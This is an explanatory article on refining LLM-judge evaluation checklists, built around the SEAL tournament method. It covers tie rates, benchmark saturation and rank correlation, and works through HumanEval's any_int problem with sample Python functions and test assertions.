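# Refining evaluation checklists from the failures observed in candidate answers

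## How language models grade with checklists, and why strong answers tie

Checklist refinement is a method for distinguishing between language model outputs that receive the same score under ordinary grading. It builds on the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Many of these judges use a checklist of specific questions about each answer, which someone usually writes before seeing any answers. Such a checklist can identify plainly bad answers but still give every good one the same score. In refinement, a second model compares the answers, finds where some of them fail, and writes narrower questions based on those failures.

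Suppose two models each write a function to sort a list of surnames alphabetically. Both functions pass all the tests, in which every name begins with a capital letter, but they order "de Souza" and "Zhou" differently. One ignores capitalization and puts de Souza first, while the other follows a common computer ordering, in which every capital comes before every small letter, and puts de Souza last. A judge then grades them on the item "handles spec details not directly tested", which *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used as a starting item for code ("spec" is the specification, the written description of the task). The item doesn't mention letter case, so it gives the judge no reason to prefer either function. The judge might consider case anyway, but it could just as well mark both as satisfactory. A more specific item, "Correctly places names that begin with a small letter", would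 distinguish the two functions.

Each function in this example is a candidate, meaning a model's output for a given task. The candidates for a task form its candidate pool. The item about untested details belongs under a principle, a broad dimension of quality such as correctness or robustness. Each checklist item is a specific question or check on which the judge gives a verdict. Items can change during an evaluation, but principles stay fixed. A seed item is a generic item written before looking at the candidates. A refined item, such as the one about small letters, comes from comparing them.

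### Judging formats and ties

LLM judges work in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one candidate and gives it a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In listwise ranking, it reads the whole pool and puts the candidates in order. In pairwise comparison, it reads two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie. Judging eight candidates takes eight calls with pointwise scoring, one with listwise ranking, and 28 with a comparison of every pair. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preference data, and pointwise scoring with work where a mark has to mean something by itself, such as feedback to students.

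Pointwise scoring, in which a judge scores each answer separately, produces many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the pairs tied. Ties arise partly because judges give high scores to both answers in a pair. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, across 12 judge models, the preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones only slightly lower. Whole-number scales also increase the number of ties. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which tested evaluators of research ideas, LLM judges that had to give whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while the paper's own trained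 scoring models tied on about 1% or fewer.

Judges that compare two answers directly also produce ties. *SEAL* instructs its judge to vote "tie" when it finds only cosmetic differences. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess the relevance of text passages, also counts a tie when the judge's preference flips after the two passages swap places. By this measure, the tie rate ranged from about 24% to over 45%, and it rose as the passages got closer in quality. When a judge didn't pick the better passage, it had usually failed to distinguish the two rather than consistently preferred the worse one.

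### Decisive verdicts and correct ones

An evaluator should be both decisive and valid. Decisiveness is how often, and by how much, its verdicts separate candidates instead of leaving them tied, and validity is whether those verdicts track real differences in quality. A coin toss would break every tie, but its verdicts would not be valid. An evaluator can become more decisive without adding any criteria. For example, the method in *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the judge's whole probability distribution over possible marks, which yields nearly continuous scores and makes exact ties unlikely. However, a gap of 0.03 between two such scores may not reflect a difference in quality.

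Landesberg's experiments include a case of each outcome. Adjusting the scores of five judge models for answer length broke ties and slightly improved the average quality of the answers selected, but among the pairs the judges now separated, the share they ranked correctly fell by 3.7 percentage points. Direct comparison worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, switching GPT-5 from separate marks to pairwise judging cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the separate marks had tied but the reference scores differed, the pairwise verdicts were 78.5% accurate, so the judge could often detect differences that its separate marks had missed. But in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt and a full accounting of cost, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

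The same study also gives a reason to test judges specifically on strong answers. GPT-5's marks correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, though the judge was no better at choosing between good answers.

### From overall marks to yes/no questions

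Checklists became popular as a way to address a different problem, the vagueness of overall marks. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the common practice of asking a judge to rate a text from 1 to 5 on a broad quality such as fluency. Many things affect fluency, and nobody has told the judge what separates a 3 from a 4, so different judge models give different marks to the same text. Models also struggle to tell high-quality texts apart on such scales.

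In the CheckEval procedure, people choose the qualities to assess, divide them into narrower ones and write a yes/no question for each. GPT-4o then adds broader and narrower variants of these questions. For example, it turns "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" into a question about the spelling of proper nouns. A filter removes questions that overlap, don't address the intended quality, or for which "yes" isn't the better answer. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

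Lee and colleagues tried this with 12 judge models on summaries and dialogue. The clearest gain was in agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On summaries, it rose from 0.09 under the older 1–5 method to 0.48. Correlation with human ratings improved less evenly. On summaries, it rose from 0.32 to 0.50 with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 with Mistral-Large. On dialogue, it fell from 0.58 to 0.47 with the smaller Mistral-Small. Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the comparison with human ratings is better evidence of validity, and that evidence for checklists is good but not overwhelming.

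CheckEval does not remove ties among strong texts, and its scoring can create them. Two summaries that earn "yes" on all 20 questions both score 1.00, even if they differ in ways the questions miss. Using GPT-4o to expand the set of questions helped a little. Without the added questions, the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 on dialogue. But GPT-4o wrote them without comparing the texts to be graded, so they were not based on how those texts actually differed. Lee and colleagues add that a yes/no answer suits a long text poorly when its first half is clear and its second half is not.

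Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) later tested whether checklists help at all in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, combining six ways of writing checklists with eight judge models. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and used one only where the ten verdicts disagreed enough. This selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations for pairwise comparison and in none for pointwise scoring. No way of writing checklists was best in every case, but for GPT-4o the best in both formats was putting the expected content in the items, as in "Does the response state that Mount Everest's height is 8,849m?"

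Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time, using a single small judge model. In checklists that had made the judge agree less with people, about 40% of the items contributed to the drop, though usually only slightly. Manual review found over 85% of a sample of these items usable, and many matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers suspect that the human ratings are partly to blame, since people do not apply their own criteria consistently. That is plausible, and it makes new checklist items hard to validate, because a reasonable-looking question can still move verdicts away from the human ratings usually used to test validity.

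*Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its checklists draw on the content of the answers as well as the task. With them, a small open model chose the better of two answers to reasoning questions in 11 languages 77% of the time, against 64% without them. However, the 64% figure comes from another team's tests, and the method also uses machine translation, so the checklists may not account for the whole improvement. *AutoChecklist* (2026) packages ten competing checklist methods in one tool. They differ, among other things, in whether the checklist's writer sees a reference answer, whether all items count equally, and whether the questions are revised afterwards.

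### Saturation

Ties matter most on a saturated benchmark, where top systems score too closely for the benchmark's metric to rank them. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is an example. Chen and colleagues list eight models on 162 of its problems, and the share solved ranges from 0.963 to 1.00, a difference of six problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shares the top score, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 comes seventh.

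Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this idea into a test. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and compute the standard error of the gap between them, √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]. Here n is the square root of the number of test questions, a deliberate discount that keeps very large benchmarks from dominating. If the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, the models count as indistinguishable. For 162 problems n is about 12.7, and even the distance between the first and last of the eight models, 0.037, lies well inside the margin of roughly 0.10. (Without the discount, 162 problems would just separate first from last, but still not first from sixth.)

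Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are close both to each other and to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models have similar but lower scores, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may still score differently from one another on it. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

The usual response is a harder test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its main index in October, dropping saturated questions from one component and adding harder or newer tests elsewhere. Evaluators can also keep the old tasks and answers and grade the answers more finely, as *SEAL* does with a tournament whose checklist grows between rounds.

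Some independent evidence supports blaming the grading as well as the tasks. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges mark the same five models' answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and the ranking of the models changed with the judge. Mathematicians examined a sample of the disagreements and, excluding errors in the dataset, found the older judge wrong in 96.4% of them. These judges were checking final answers against a key, which is simpler than weighing two correct programs.

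### Comparing two rankings

A finer grading method produces a new ranking, and researchers then need to know how far it matches a ranking they already trust. The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho). For n models without ties, take the number of places each model moves between the two rankings, square these numbers and add them up to get D. Then ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). With three models whose trusted order is A, B, C, the formula reduces to 1 − D/4:

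| New order | Places moved by A, B, C | D | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 2, 1, 1 | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 2, 0, 2 | 8 | −1 |

A ρ of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and 0 means no relation. A value of 0 is not possible with three models. Small changes affect ρ less in longer rankings. With eight models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ only from 1 to about 0.98, even if they are the top two.

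A high ρ is evidence of validity when the ranking used for comparison comes from careful human experts. It is weaker evidence when that ranking comes from the same LLM judge working in a different format, because a bias that both rankings share will count as agreement.

### Two kinds of meta-judge

Researchers use the word "meta-judge" for two different jobs. In most of the literature it means a model that grades judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work and describes the meta-judge as a "judge of judges" that receives the task, the answers and a judge's evaluation of them, then validates, criticises or corrects that evaluation. The system in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), for instance, picks out the correct judgments from a mixed set. In Meta-Rewarding, a training method the survey also covers, one model writes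 answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgments to learn to judge better. The survey reports that ties were a problem there too, because the method's 5-point scale produced so many that small improvements became hard to detect as training went on.

In checklist refinement, the meta-judge rewrites or extends the checklist and leaves the verdicts to the judge. In the surname example, a meta-judge that grades judgments might flag that the judge had overlooked the letter-case problem. A meta-judge that refines checklists would instead add an item about lowercase letters, and the judge would then compare the functions using that item. Silva and colleagues warn that stacking language models has limited value, because the models share similar biases and mostly check one another for consistency rather than truth. Their warning is about grading judgments, but it applies equally to a model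 that writes the criteria. If that model shares the judge's blind spots, it may miss the same failures or write a question that presents a shared bias as a standard.

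## How a meta-judge turns an observed failure into a new check

SEAL, short for Seeded Elimination with Adaptive LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge, refines a checklist during a knockout tournament. Chen and colleagues, at ByteDance and City University of Hong Kong, published it in May 2026. For each benchmark task, SEAL compares eight models' existing answers in pairs and adds to the checklist as it eliminates answers. GPT-5.5 serves as both judge and meta-judge, with a different prompt for each role. The prompts include no test results, so on a programming task a "failure" is something GPT-5.5 notices by reading the code.

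### From eight answers to a bracket

Before the tournament, Chen and colleagues choose fixed principles for each type of task and write one seed item per principle. Programming has six principles: functional correctness, interface and integration, robustness in edge cases (valid but unusual inputs), efficiency, code quality, and safety. Mathematics has four, and question answering and tool use have five each. The principles for each task type have weights that add up to 1.

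GPT-5.5 first reads all eight answers in a single call and sorts them into tiers from best to worst, with equivalent answers in the same tier. The tiers are used only to set up a knockout bracket, so the order within a tier doesn't matter. SEAL spreads the likely strong answers across the bracket so that they don't eliminate each other early. Four quarter-finals, two semi-finals and a final make seven matches, while comparing every pair would take 28. However, SEAL never compares most pairs directly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an early mistake can carry through to the final ranking.

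### How the judge votes

In each match, the judge receives the task, the principles, the current checklist and two answers, one called left and the other right. It votes "left", "right" or "tie" on every principle and every checklist item, and gives each vote a confidence between 0 and 1. For each principle it also writes a one-sentence reason that cites something observable in the answers. The prompt then defines the verdict by a sum over the principles:

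S = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

Here m is the number of principles, c is the confidence of a vote, and v is −1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for a tie. The left answer wins if S is negative, the right answer wins if S is positive, and the match is a tie if S is "effectively zero".

This arithmetic keeps the judge from naming a winner on general impression. However, only the sign of S matters, so a single vote at confidence 0.1 can decide a match just as six votes at 0.9 can, unless 0.1 counts as effectively zero. The prompt gives no threshold for that. The judge can therefore name a winner with hardly any evidence that the verdict is valid.

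Each match also gets only one call. On 162 programming problems, the tournament without refinement used 1,296 calls, or eight per problem, with one to sort the candidates and seven for the matches. That leaves none for repeating a match with the two answers swapped. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) describes such swaps as a common remedy for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It also notes that models may favour their own outputs and those of related models. This could matter in SEAL because the judge's prompt template has a slot for each model's name next to its answer. If real names go there, the prompt shows GPT-5.5 when it is judging another OpenAI model.

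### Writing the new item

After a close match, the meta-judge receives the task, both answers, the judge's evidence on each principle for the losing answer, and the current checklist with a count of the items under each principle. Its prompt describes the match as a strong answer losing to a slightly better one. The meta-judge must write exactly one new item that captures the deciding difference. It also names the principle the item belongs to, explains the difference in a sentence, and supplies two short snippets, one showing the better behaviour and one the worse. SEAL adds the item to the checklist for later matches.

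If the function that ignores capitalization won by a narrow margin in the surname example, the meta-judge could write the item about lowercase letters, attach it to edge-case robustness, and use the two orderings as its snippets.

The meta-judge takes the match result as given. Its prompt doesn't let it report that the wrong answer won, so if the judge made a mistake, the new checklist item can be based on that mistake and then used to judge later matches.

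The loser is also out of the tournament by then, so the new item can separate later candidates only if some of the remaining ones differ in the same way. If they all handle small letters correctly, they will always tie on it. The winner enters the next round having already shown the behaviour the item rewards, so as long as the judge applies the item consistently, the winner can win or tie on it but not lose.

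### An invented match

The following match and its numbers are invented. A semi-final compares two functions like those in the surname example. Only the left one ignores capitalization. With only the seed checklist, the judge finds no concrete difference and votes "tie" on all six principles, so S is 0 and the match is a tie.

The meta-judge wrote the item about small letters after a quarter-final. Adding it to the checklist draws the judge's attention to "de Souza". The judge then votes "left" on edge-case robustness with confidence 0.8 and "tie" on the other five principles. S is now 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, so the left function wins.

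The new item breaks the tie in favor of the left function, which is correct if the task called for ordinary alphabetical order. If the task specified the computer's default ordering, the right function is better, and the item has replaced a harmless tie with a wrong verdict.

In this match, the item changed the result by changing the vote on a principle. There is good evidence that one criterion can affect the verdict on another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judges' verdicts when they assess each criterion in a separate call and when they assess all the criteria together. On a set of medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts both ways for only 36% of them. Random variation does not explain the shifts, because every judge's repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time. Adding criteria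 from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts.

A new item could therefore influence the judge's decisions on unrelated principles. Xu and colleagues found that just changing the order of the criteria also shifts scores. Both studies used open models that scored one answer at a time, so they don't show how strong these effects are when GPT-5.5 compares two answers. The effects are also not always harmful. According to the interference study, related criteria may give a judge useful context, as the new item does in the invented match.

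### From the bracket to a ranking of models

The bracket settles only first and second place. Two candidates lost in the semi-finals and four in the quarter-finals. SEAL ranks candidates that lost in the same round by their total margin on the principles. In an invented example, one losing semi-finalist won its quarter-final by 1.5 and lost its semi-final by 0.8, for a total of +0.7. The other won by 0.4 and lost by 0.2, for a total of +0.2, so the first takes third place.

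Candidates that lost in the quarter-finals have played only one match each, so places five to eight depend on how heavily each lost, even though they faced different opponents. A good candidate that met the eventual champion can finish below a weaker one that faced an easier opponent.

SEAL combines the tasks into one ranking with a normalized Borda score. On each task, a model earns one point for every rival it finishes above. With eight models, each earns between 0 and 7 points, which are divided by 7 to give a score between 0 and 1. A model that comes first, third and last on three tasks scores 1, 0.71 and 0, for an average of 0.57. If two models tie overall, the one with the larger average margin on the principles ranks higher. Because the Borda score depends only on places, winning a final by one uncertain vote counts as much as winning it by a wide margin.

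Chen and colleagues do not give their exact formula, but it must differ from the standard one, perhaps in how it treats ties. Under the standard formula, the scores of eight models always add up to 4, but the eight SEAL scores on BFCL-v2, a benchmark of tool use, add up to about 3.5.

### Rules for a new item

The meta-judge's prompt sets six rules, most of which address known weaknesses of model-written checklists (many papers call them rubrics). Such checklists can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers. The model chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a checklist, but only 42.9% with one it wrote from the task alone.

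A new item must not duplicate or paraphrase an existing one, because the same consideration could then count several times. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) warns of this distortion in a method where a model writes criteria from the viewpoints of several roles. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error rate of a judge that combines many criteria. Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they contribute separate information, so ten items that always err together are no more useful than one. It is less clear how similar two items have to be before one should be removed. The method in *Many Voices, One Reward* deletes only word-for-word repeats, because a criterion may be important if several roles suggest similar versions of it, while SEAL is stricter and also bans paraphrases.

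Each new item must also belong to exactly one fixed principle. An item that combined speed and readability would be hard to interpret, because a vote for "left" could refer to either. The restriction also keeps the scoring stable, because the principles behind the margins stay the same as the checklist grows. Each new item must also distinguish two neighbouring levels of quality on a five-point scale, such as 5 and 4, which directs the meta-judge towards small differences between good answers rather than gross failures.

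The meta-judge should prefer adding items under principles that have few so far. Without this preference, a checklist for code could fill up with questions about correctness and neglect efficiency or safety. Checklists written by models often have gaps. Of the methods tested in *RubricBench* (2026), CheckEval recovered the largest share of the criteria in human-written checklists, at only 53.8%. But the preference is weak. SEAL starts with one item per principle, so the preference cannot influence the first addition, and the meta-judge may ignore it when the deciding difference clearly belongs under a principle with more items.

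New items must describe concretely what a good answer does, which rules out vague advice such as "be efficient". The best evidence for positive wording comes from Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 requirements for emotional-support conversations in four forms: a plain statement, a negated sentence, one with a condition and one with an exception. Six inexpensive judge models from three companies then applied them. On short test dialogues with English items, agreement between judges from different companies, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for plain statements, 0.78 for negated ones, and 0.73 for items with conditions or exceptions. One Korean item required that the counsellor not end without summarizing. A judge correctly stated that the counsellor had summarized, then marked the requirement as violated.

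The two snippets are meant to help the judge understand the item as the meta-judge intended. Han and Kim also offer some support for this. Adding one example that met the requirement and one that violated it raised agreement on negated English items from 0.78 to 0.85. This result may not carry over to SEAL's items, which should not contain negations. The study also measured consistency, not accuracy, and wording may matter less for stronger judges. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran for reference, gave different verdicts on equivalent wordings in at most 3.5% of the test cases.

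Finally, a new item must not require anything beyond the task, which model-written items tend to do. *RubricBench* classes 17.9% of the criteria in model-written checklists as barely necessary, against 10.1% in human-written ones. In one of its examples, which has an impossible instruction to "handle all cases", the human checklist rewarded an answer that admitted the limits of its code, while the model's checklist rewarded one that merely looked complete. *RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that models often write criteria that appear in none of the human checklists for the same question.

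Judges can invent requirements even when the checklist is sound. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an answer correctly described a filter for code copied from public sources. The judge failed it for not calling the filter a necessary safeguard, though the criterion didn't require the answer to say so. SEAL's judge prompt therefore contains its own ban on adding requirements.

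This last rule conflicts with the meta-judge's main instruction, which is to find the difference that decided the match. When two answers both do everything the task explicitly requires, they often differ on something the task left open. The surname item is borderline because an instruction to sort names alphabetically suggests ignoring capitalization without explicitly requiring it.

All six rules are only instructions in a prompt, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate step to reject items that break them. Other methods do filter their criteria. For example, Shen and colleagues, who also derive criteria from sample answers, discard any criterion that favours a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's.

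### Where the paper's text and prompts differ

The main text of the SEAL paper and the prompts in its appendix describe somewhat different procedures, which affects how much a refined checklist item can influence the winner. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that software computes the winner from the votes on both principles and checklist items, but the sum in the appendix prompt includes only the votes on principles. The table compares the two versions using invented votes, with unlisted votes treated as ties and votes weighted only by confidence.

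| Invented votes | Sum over principles only | Sum over principles and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All tie | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| Robustness: left, 0.8. New item: left, 0.9 | −0.8, left wins | −1.7, left wins |
| Code quality: right, 0.6. New item: left, 0.9 | +0.6, right wins | −0.3, left wins |

If only votes on principles count, a refined item can affect the result only by changing how the judge votes on those principles. If checklist votes count too, the item can outvote a principle, as in the last row. The ban on duplicates then matters more, because each added item gives more weight to the quality it measures.

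The prompt's sum also omits the principle weights, which could change the winner too. Suppose the judge votes "left" on correctness with confidence 0.8 and "right" on code quality with confidence 0.9. Without weights, the sum is −0.8 + 0.9 = +0.1, and the answer on the right wins. If correctness had a weight of 0.4 and code quality 0.1, the sum would be −0.32 + 0.09 = −0.23, and the answer on the left would win.

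The two accounts also differ on when the checklist changes. In the main text, the meta-judge reviews the evidence after each round and looks for principles that still do not separate the candidates. In the appendix, it writes an item after a single close match, using the two answers from that match. If updates follow rounds, all four quarter-finals use the seed checklist, and refined items can be used in at most three of the seven matches, the two semi-finals and the final. Refinement then cannot influence which four candidates make up the bottom half of each task's ranking or how those four rank among themselves.

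If SEAL runs the matches one after another and updates the checklist after close ones, an item added after the first quarter-final could be used in the other six matches. But candidates in the same round would then be judged against different checklists, and the order of the matches could affect the result.

A match in which every principle ties is the clearest sign that the checklist is too coarse, but it gives the meta-judge no winner and loser to compare. The review described in the main text could include such a match, but the printed prompt doesn't fit it. Chen and colleagues also don't explain which candidate advances after a tie.

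The paper describes SEAL as refining a generic item into concrete checks for any_int, a HumanEval problem, but under the printed prompt the meta-judge can only add items. The generic item therefore stays on the list, and the judge keeps voting on it. New items also carry a label for five-level scoring, although the judge votes only "left", "right" or "tie".

The number of calls suggests that SEAL may rarely add new checklist items. It makes about 3.9 calls per task beyond the eight for sorting and matches. These extra calls cover both writing new items and what Chen and colleagues call "local critique" in the semi-finals and final, for which they print no prompt. If each of those three matches gets one critique call, about 0.9 calls per task remain for writing items. At one item per call, that is less than one new item per task on average. The paper names a GitHub repository for SEAL, but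 the printed procedure is too incomplete to show which version produced the results.

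## One programming problem examined closely

The SEAL paper briefly describes refinement on a single problem, any_int from HumanEval. The checklist began with the generic item "handles spec details not directly tested". Chen and colleagues report that SEAL refined it into four concrete checks on how a function validates its inputs: whether it uses isinstance (Python's built-in type test), checks all three arguments, rejects floats (numbers with a decimal point) that have whole values, such as 3.0, and avoids silently converting numbers with int(). The judge could barely distinguish the candidates using the generic item, but reached decisive verdicts with the new checks.

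HumanEval is public, so anyone can compare the four checks with the problem's text, reference solution and ten tests. The checks on floats and conversion mostly repeat an existing test. The check on all three arguments identifies a bug that the tests miss. The isinstance check can penalize a correct function.

### The task and its tests

The task is to write a function that takes three numbers and returns true if all three are integers and one equals the sum of the other two, and false otherwise. The four examples in the text include any_int(5, 2, 7), which should return True, and any_int(3.6, -2.2, 2), which should return False.

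The reference solution is equivalent to this code. The helper adds_up is not in the original, but it keeps the later versions short.

```python
def adds_up(x, y, z):
    return x + y == z or x + z == y or y + z == x

def any_int(x, y, z):
    return (isinstance(x, int) and isinstance(y, int)
            and isinstance(z, int) and adds_up(x, y, z))
```

HumanEval grades an answer by running ten assertions, each of which pairs an input with the output it should produce. An answer passes only if all ten hold. Five of them use three integers that add up and expect True. The other five expect False:

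| Input | Do the numbers add up? | Which are floats? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 2 | No | None |
| 2.5, 2, 3 | No | First |
| 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | No | All three |
| 1.5, 5, 3.5 | Yes, 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | First and third |
| 3.0, 4, 7 | Yes, 3.0 + 4 = 7 | First |

Only the last two inputs test whether a function checks for integers. In the other three, the arithmetic alone gives False, as it does in the text's float example. A function that ignores types would therefore pass eight of the ten assertions. Every input that contains a float, in both the text and the tests, has one in first position.

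### Floats and conversion

Python's int() drops the fractional part of a number, so 2.5 becomes 2. A careless function might convert everything first and then add:

```python
def any_int(x, y, z):
    return adds_up(int(x), int(y), int(z))
```

This version passes nine assertions. It gets (1.5, 5, 3.5) right by luck, because the inputs become (1, 5, 3) and none of those numbers is the sum of the other two. It fails only on (3.0, 4, 7), where the inputs become (3, 4, 7) and it returns True.

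Another version leaves the numbers as they are but accepts any that equals a whole number:

```python
def any_int(x, y, z):
    return (all(n == int(n) for n in (x, y, z))
            and adds_up(x, y, z))
```

It handles 2.5 correctly but fails the same single assertion, because 3.0 equals 3. The function is wrong only if 3.0 doesn't count as an integer. In mathematics it does, and the task text never defines "integer", but the benchmark excludes 3.0 by asserting `any_int(3.0, 4, 7) == False`.

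The printed SEAL prompts have no slot for the assertions, so GPT-5.5 apparently had to infer that the function should reject 3.0. The hidden test does require this, which is some evidence that the check is valid. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so GPT-5.5 may have learned the problem during training. The checks "uses isinstance" and "checks all three arguments" together describe the first line of the reference solution almost exactly. Chen and colleagues attribute the checks to failures observed in the candidates, but a model could write much the same list from memory.

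Even if valid, these two checks add little to what HumanEval already measures. A candidate that converts all three arguments, or accepts 3.0 regardless of position, already fails the benchmark's test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 162 problems that Chen and colleagues used, so neither model's function can return True for 3.0, 4, 7. The checks could distinguish the two models only if one model's function mishandled a float in the second or third position. If another candidate did accept 3.0, the judge used a model call to find an error that running the code would find with almost no compute.

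### A bug the tests miss

Now suppose a function checks the type of the first argument and forgets the others:

```python
def any_int(x, y, z):
    return isinstance(x, int) and adds_up(x, y, z)
```

It passes all ten assertions, because the two that depend on types both start with a float. But any_int(1, 2.5, 3.5) returns True, since 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The task requires False, because 2.5 isn't an integer on any reading of the word. The checklist item "Checks all three arguments" therefore identifies a real error that the benchmark cannot detect. The generic item was meant to cover untested details like this one.

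The case is less clear for a function that checks only two of the three arguments. If x and y are integers and one of the three numbers is the sum of the other two, z must also be a whole number (apart from rounding errors with very large numbers). A function that skips z can therefore go wrong only on inputs such as 3, 4, 7.0, where the answer depends on whether 7.0 counts as an integer. The benchmark rejects 3.0 in first position, so it would be odd to accept 7.0 in third. But a judge given only the task text has less reason to call this a bug.

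Two more assertions would close the gap:

```python
assert any_int(3, 4.0, 7) == False
assert any_int(3, 4, 7.0) == False
```

With these added, HumanEval would fail any function that checks only one or two of the arguments. It would need no judge and would give the same result on every run, whereas a checklist item still depends on GPT-5.5 reading the code correctly.

### Checking behavior and checking technique

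A check can cover a function's behavior (what it returns for a given input) or its technique (how the code arrives at the result). "Rejects whole-valued floats" is about behavior, and anyone can test it by running the function. "Uses isinstance" is about technique, so two functions with identical outputs can get different verdicts. For ordinary numbers, issubclass(type(x), int) gives the same answer as isinstance(x, int), but a function that uses issubclass fails the check if the judge applies the wording literally.

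The criterion "Avoids silent conversion with int()" is somewhere in between. The conversion matters when it lets the function accept 3.0. A function that rejects every float before calling int() returns the same results as the reference solution, but a judge scanning for int() might mark it down.

Programmers also often compare types directly:

```python
def any_int(x, y, z):
    return (type(x) is int and type(y) is int
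            and type(z) is int and adds_up(x, y, z))
```

This version passes all ten assertions. It rejects floats in every position and converts nothing, so "uses isinstance" is the only one of the four checks it fails. Among Python's built-in types, its behavior differs from the reference solution's only for booleans. Python treats booleans as a kind of integer, with True equal to 1, so isinstance(True, int) is true, but the type of True is bool, not int. any_int(True, 1, 2) therefore returns True in the reference solution and False in this version.

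The task doesn't settle which result is right. It specifies "3 numbers", and none of its examples or assertions include a boolean. A programmer could object that True isn't a number or follow Python's convention, which treats it as one. SEAL's prompts forbid both the judge and the meta-judge from adding requirements, so the two functions should tie on this point.

The table compares the five versions of any_int. For the first two inputs, the benchmark's treatment of 3.0 implies that False is correct.

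| Version | Assertions passed | 3, 4.0, 7 | 1, 2.5, 3.5 | True, 1, 2 | Uses isinstance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 10 | False | False | True | Yes |
| Converts with int() | 9 | True | True | True | No |
| Accepts whole-valued floats | 9 | True | False | True | No |
| Checks first argument only | 10 | True | True | True | Yes |
| Compares types directly | 10 | False | False | False | No |

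### How the isinstance check could overfit

"Uses isinstance" is an example of checklist overfitting, in which a refined item captures an accidental feature of the candidates it came from. If seven functions in a pool applied isinstance to all three arguments and the eighth converted them with int(), the item would perfectly separate correct functions from incorrect ones, and a meta-judge would have good reason to write it.

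Then a ninth model submits the version that compares types directly. It is correct on every input for which the task specifies an output, but it fails the item. The version that checks only its first argument satisfies the item despite its bug, so on this item alone the judge would prefer the faulty function. An item worded as "returns False if any of the three arguments is a float" would have separated the original eight just as well and graded both new functions correctly.

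That wording would replace three of the four checks, or all four if the judge ignores technique. The checks overlap. The function that converts everything with int() doesn't use isinstance, checks no argument's type, accepts 3.0 and converts silently, so it loses four votes for a single mistake. If SEAL counts checklist votes toward the result, which the paper doesn't make clear, those votes could outweigh advantages elsewhere. The meta-judge's ban on duplicates might not prevent this, since none of the four checks paraphrases another.

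Checks on technique can be appropriate, for example when a task requires a particular method such as recursion. SEAL also has a separate principle for code quality, whose seed item covers whether code is readable and idiomatic, and a mild preference for isinstance would be defensible under that principle. But Chen and colleagues present the preference as a refinement of the functional correctness item, where two functions with equally correct outputs should get equal marks.

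### Whether more tests would find the same bug

Better tests are an alternative to a sharper checklist. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to about 764, creating HumanEval+. One of their examples resembles any_int. ChatGPT wrote a function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It passed every original test even though its last step converted the sorted list to a set, which doesn't preserve order.

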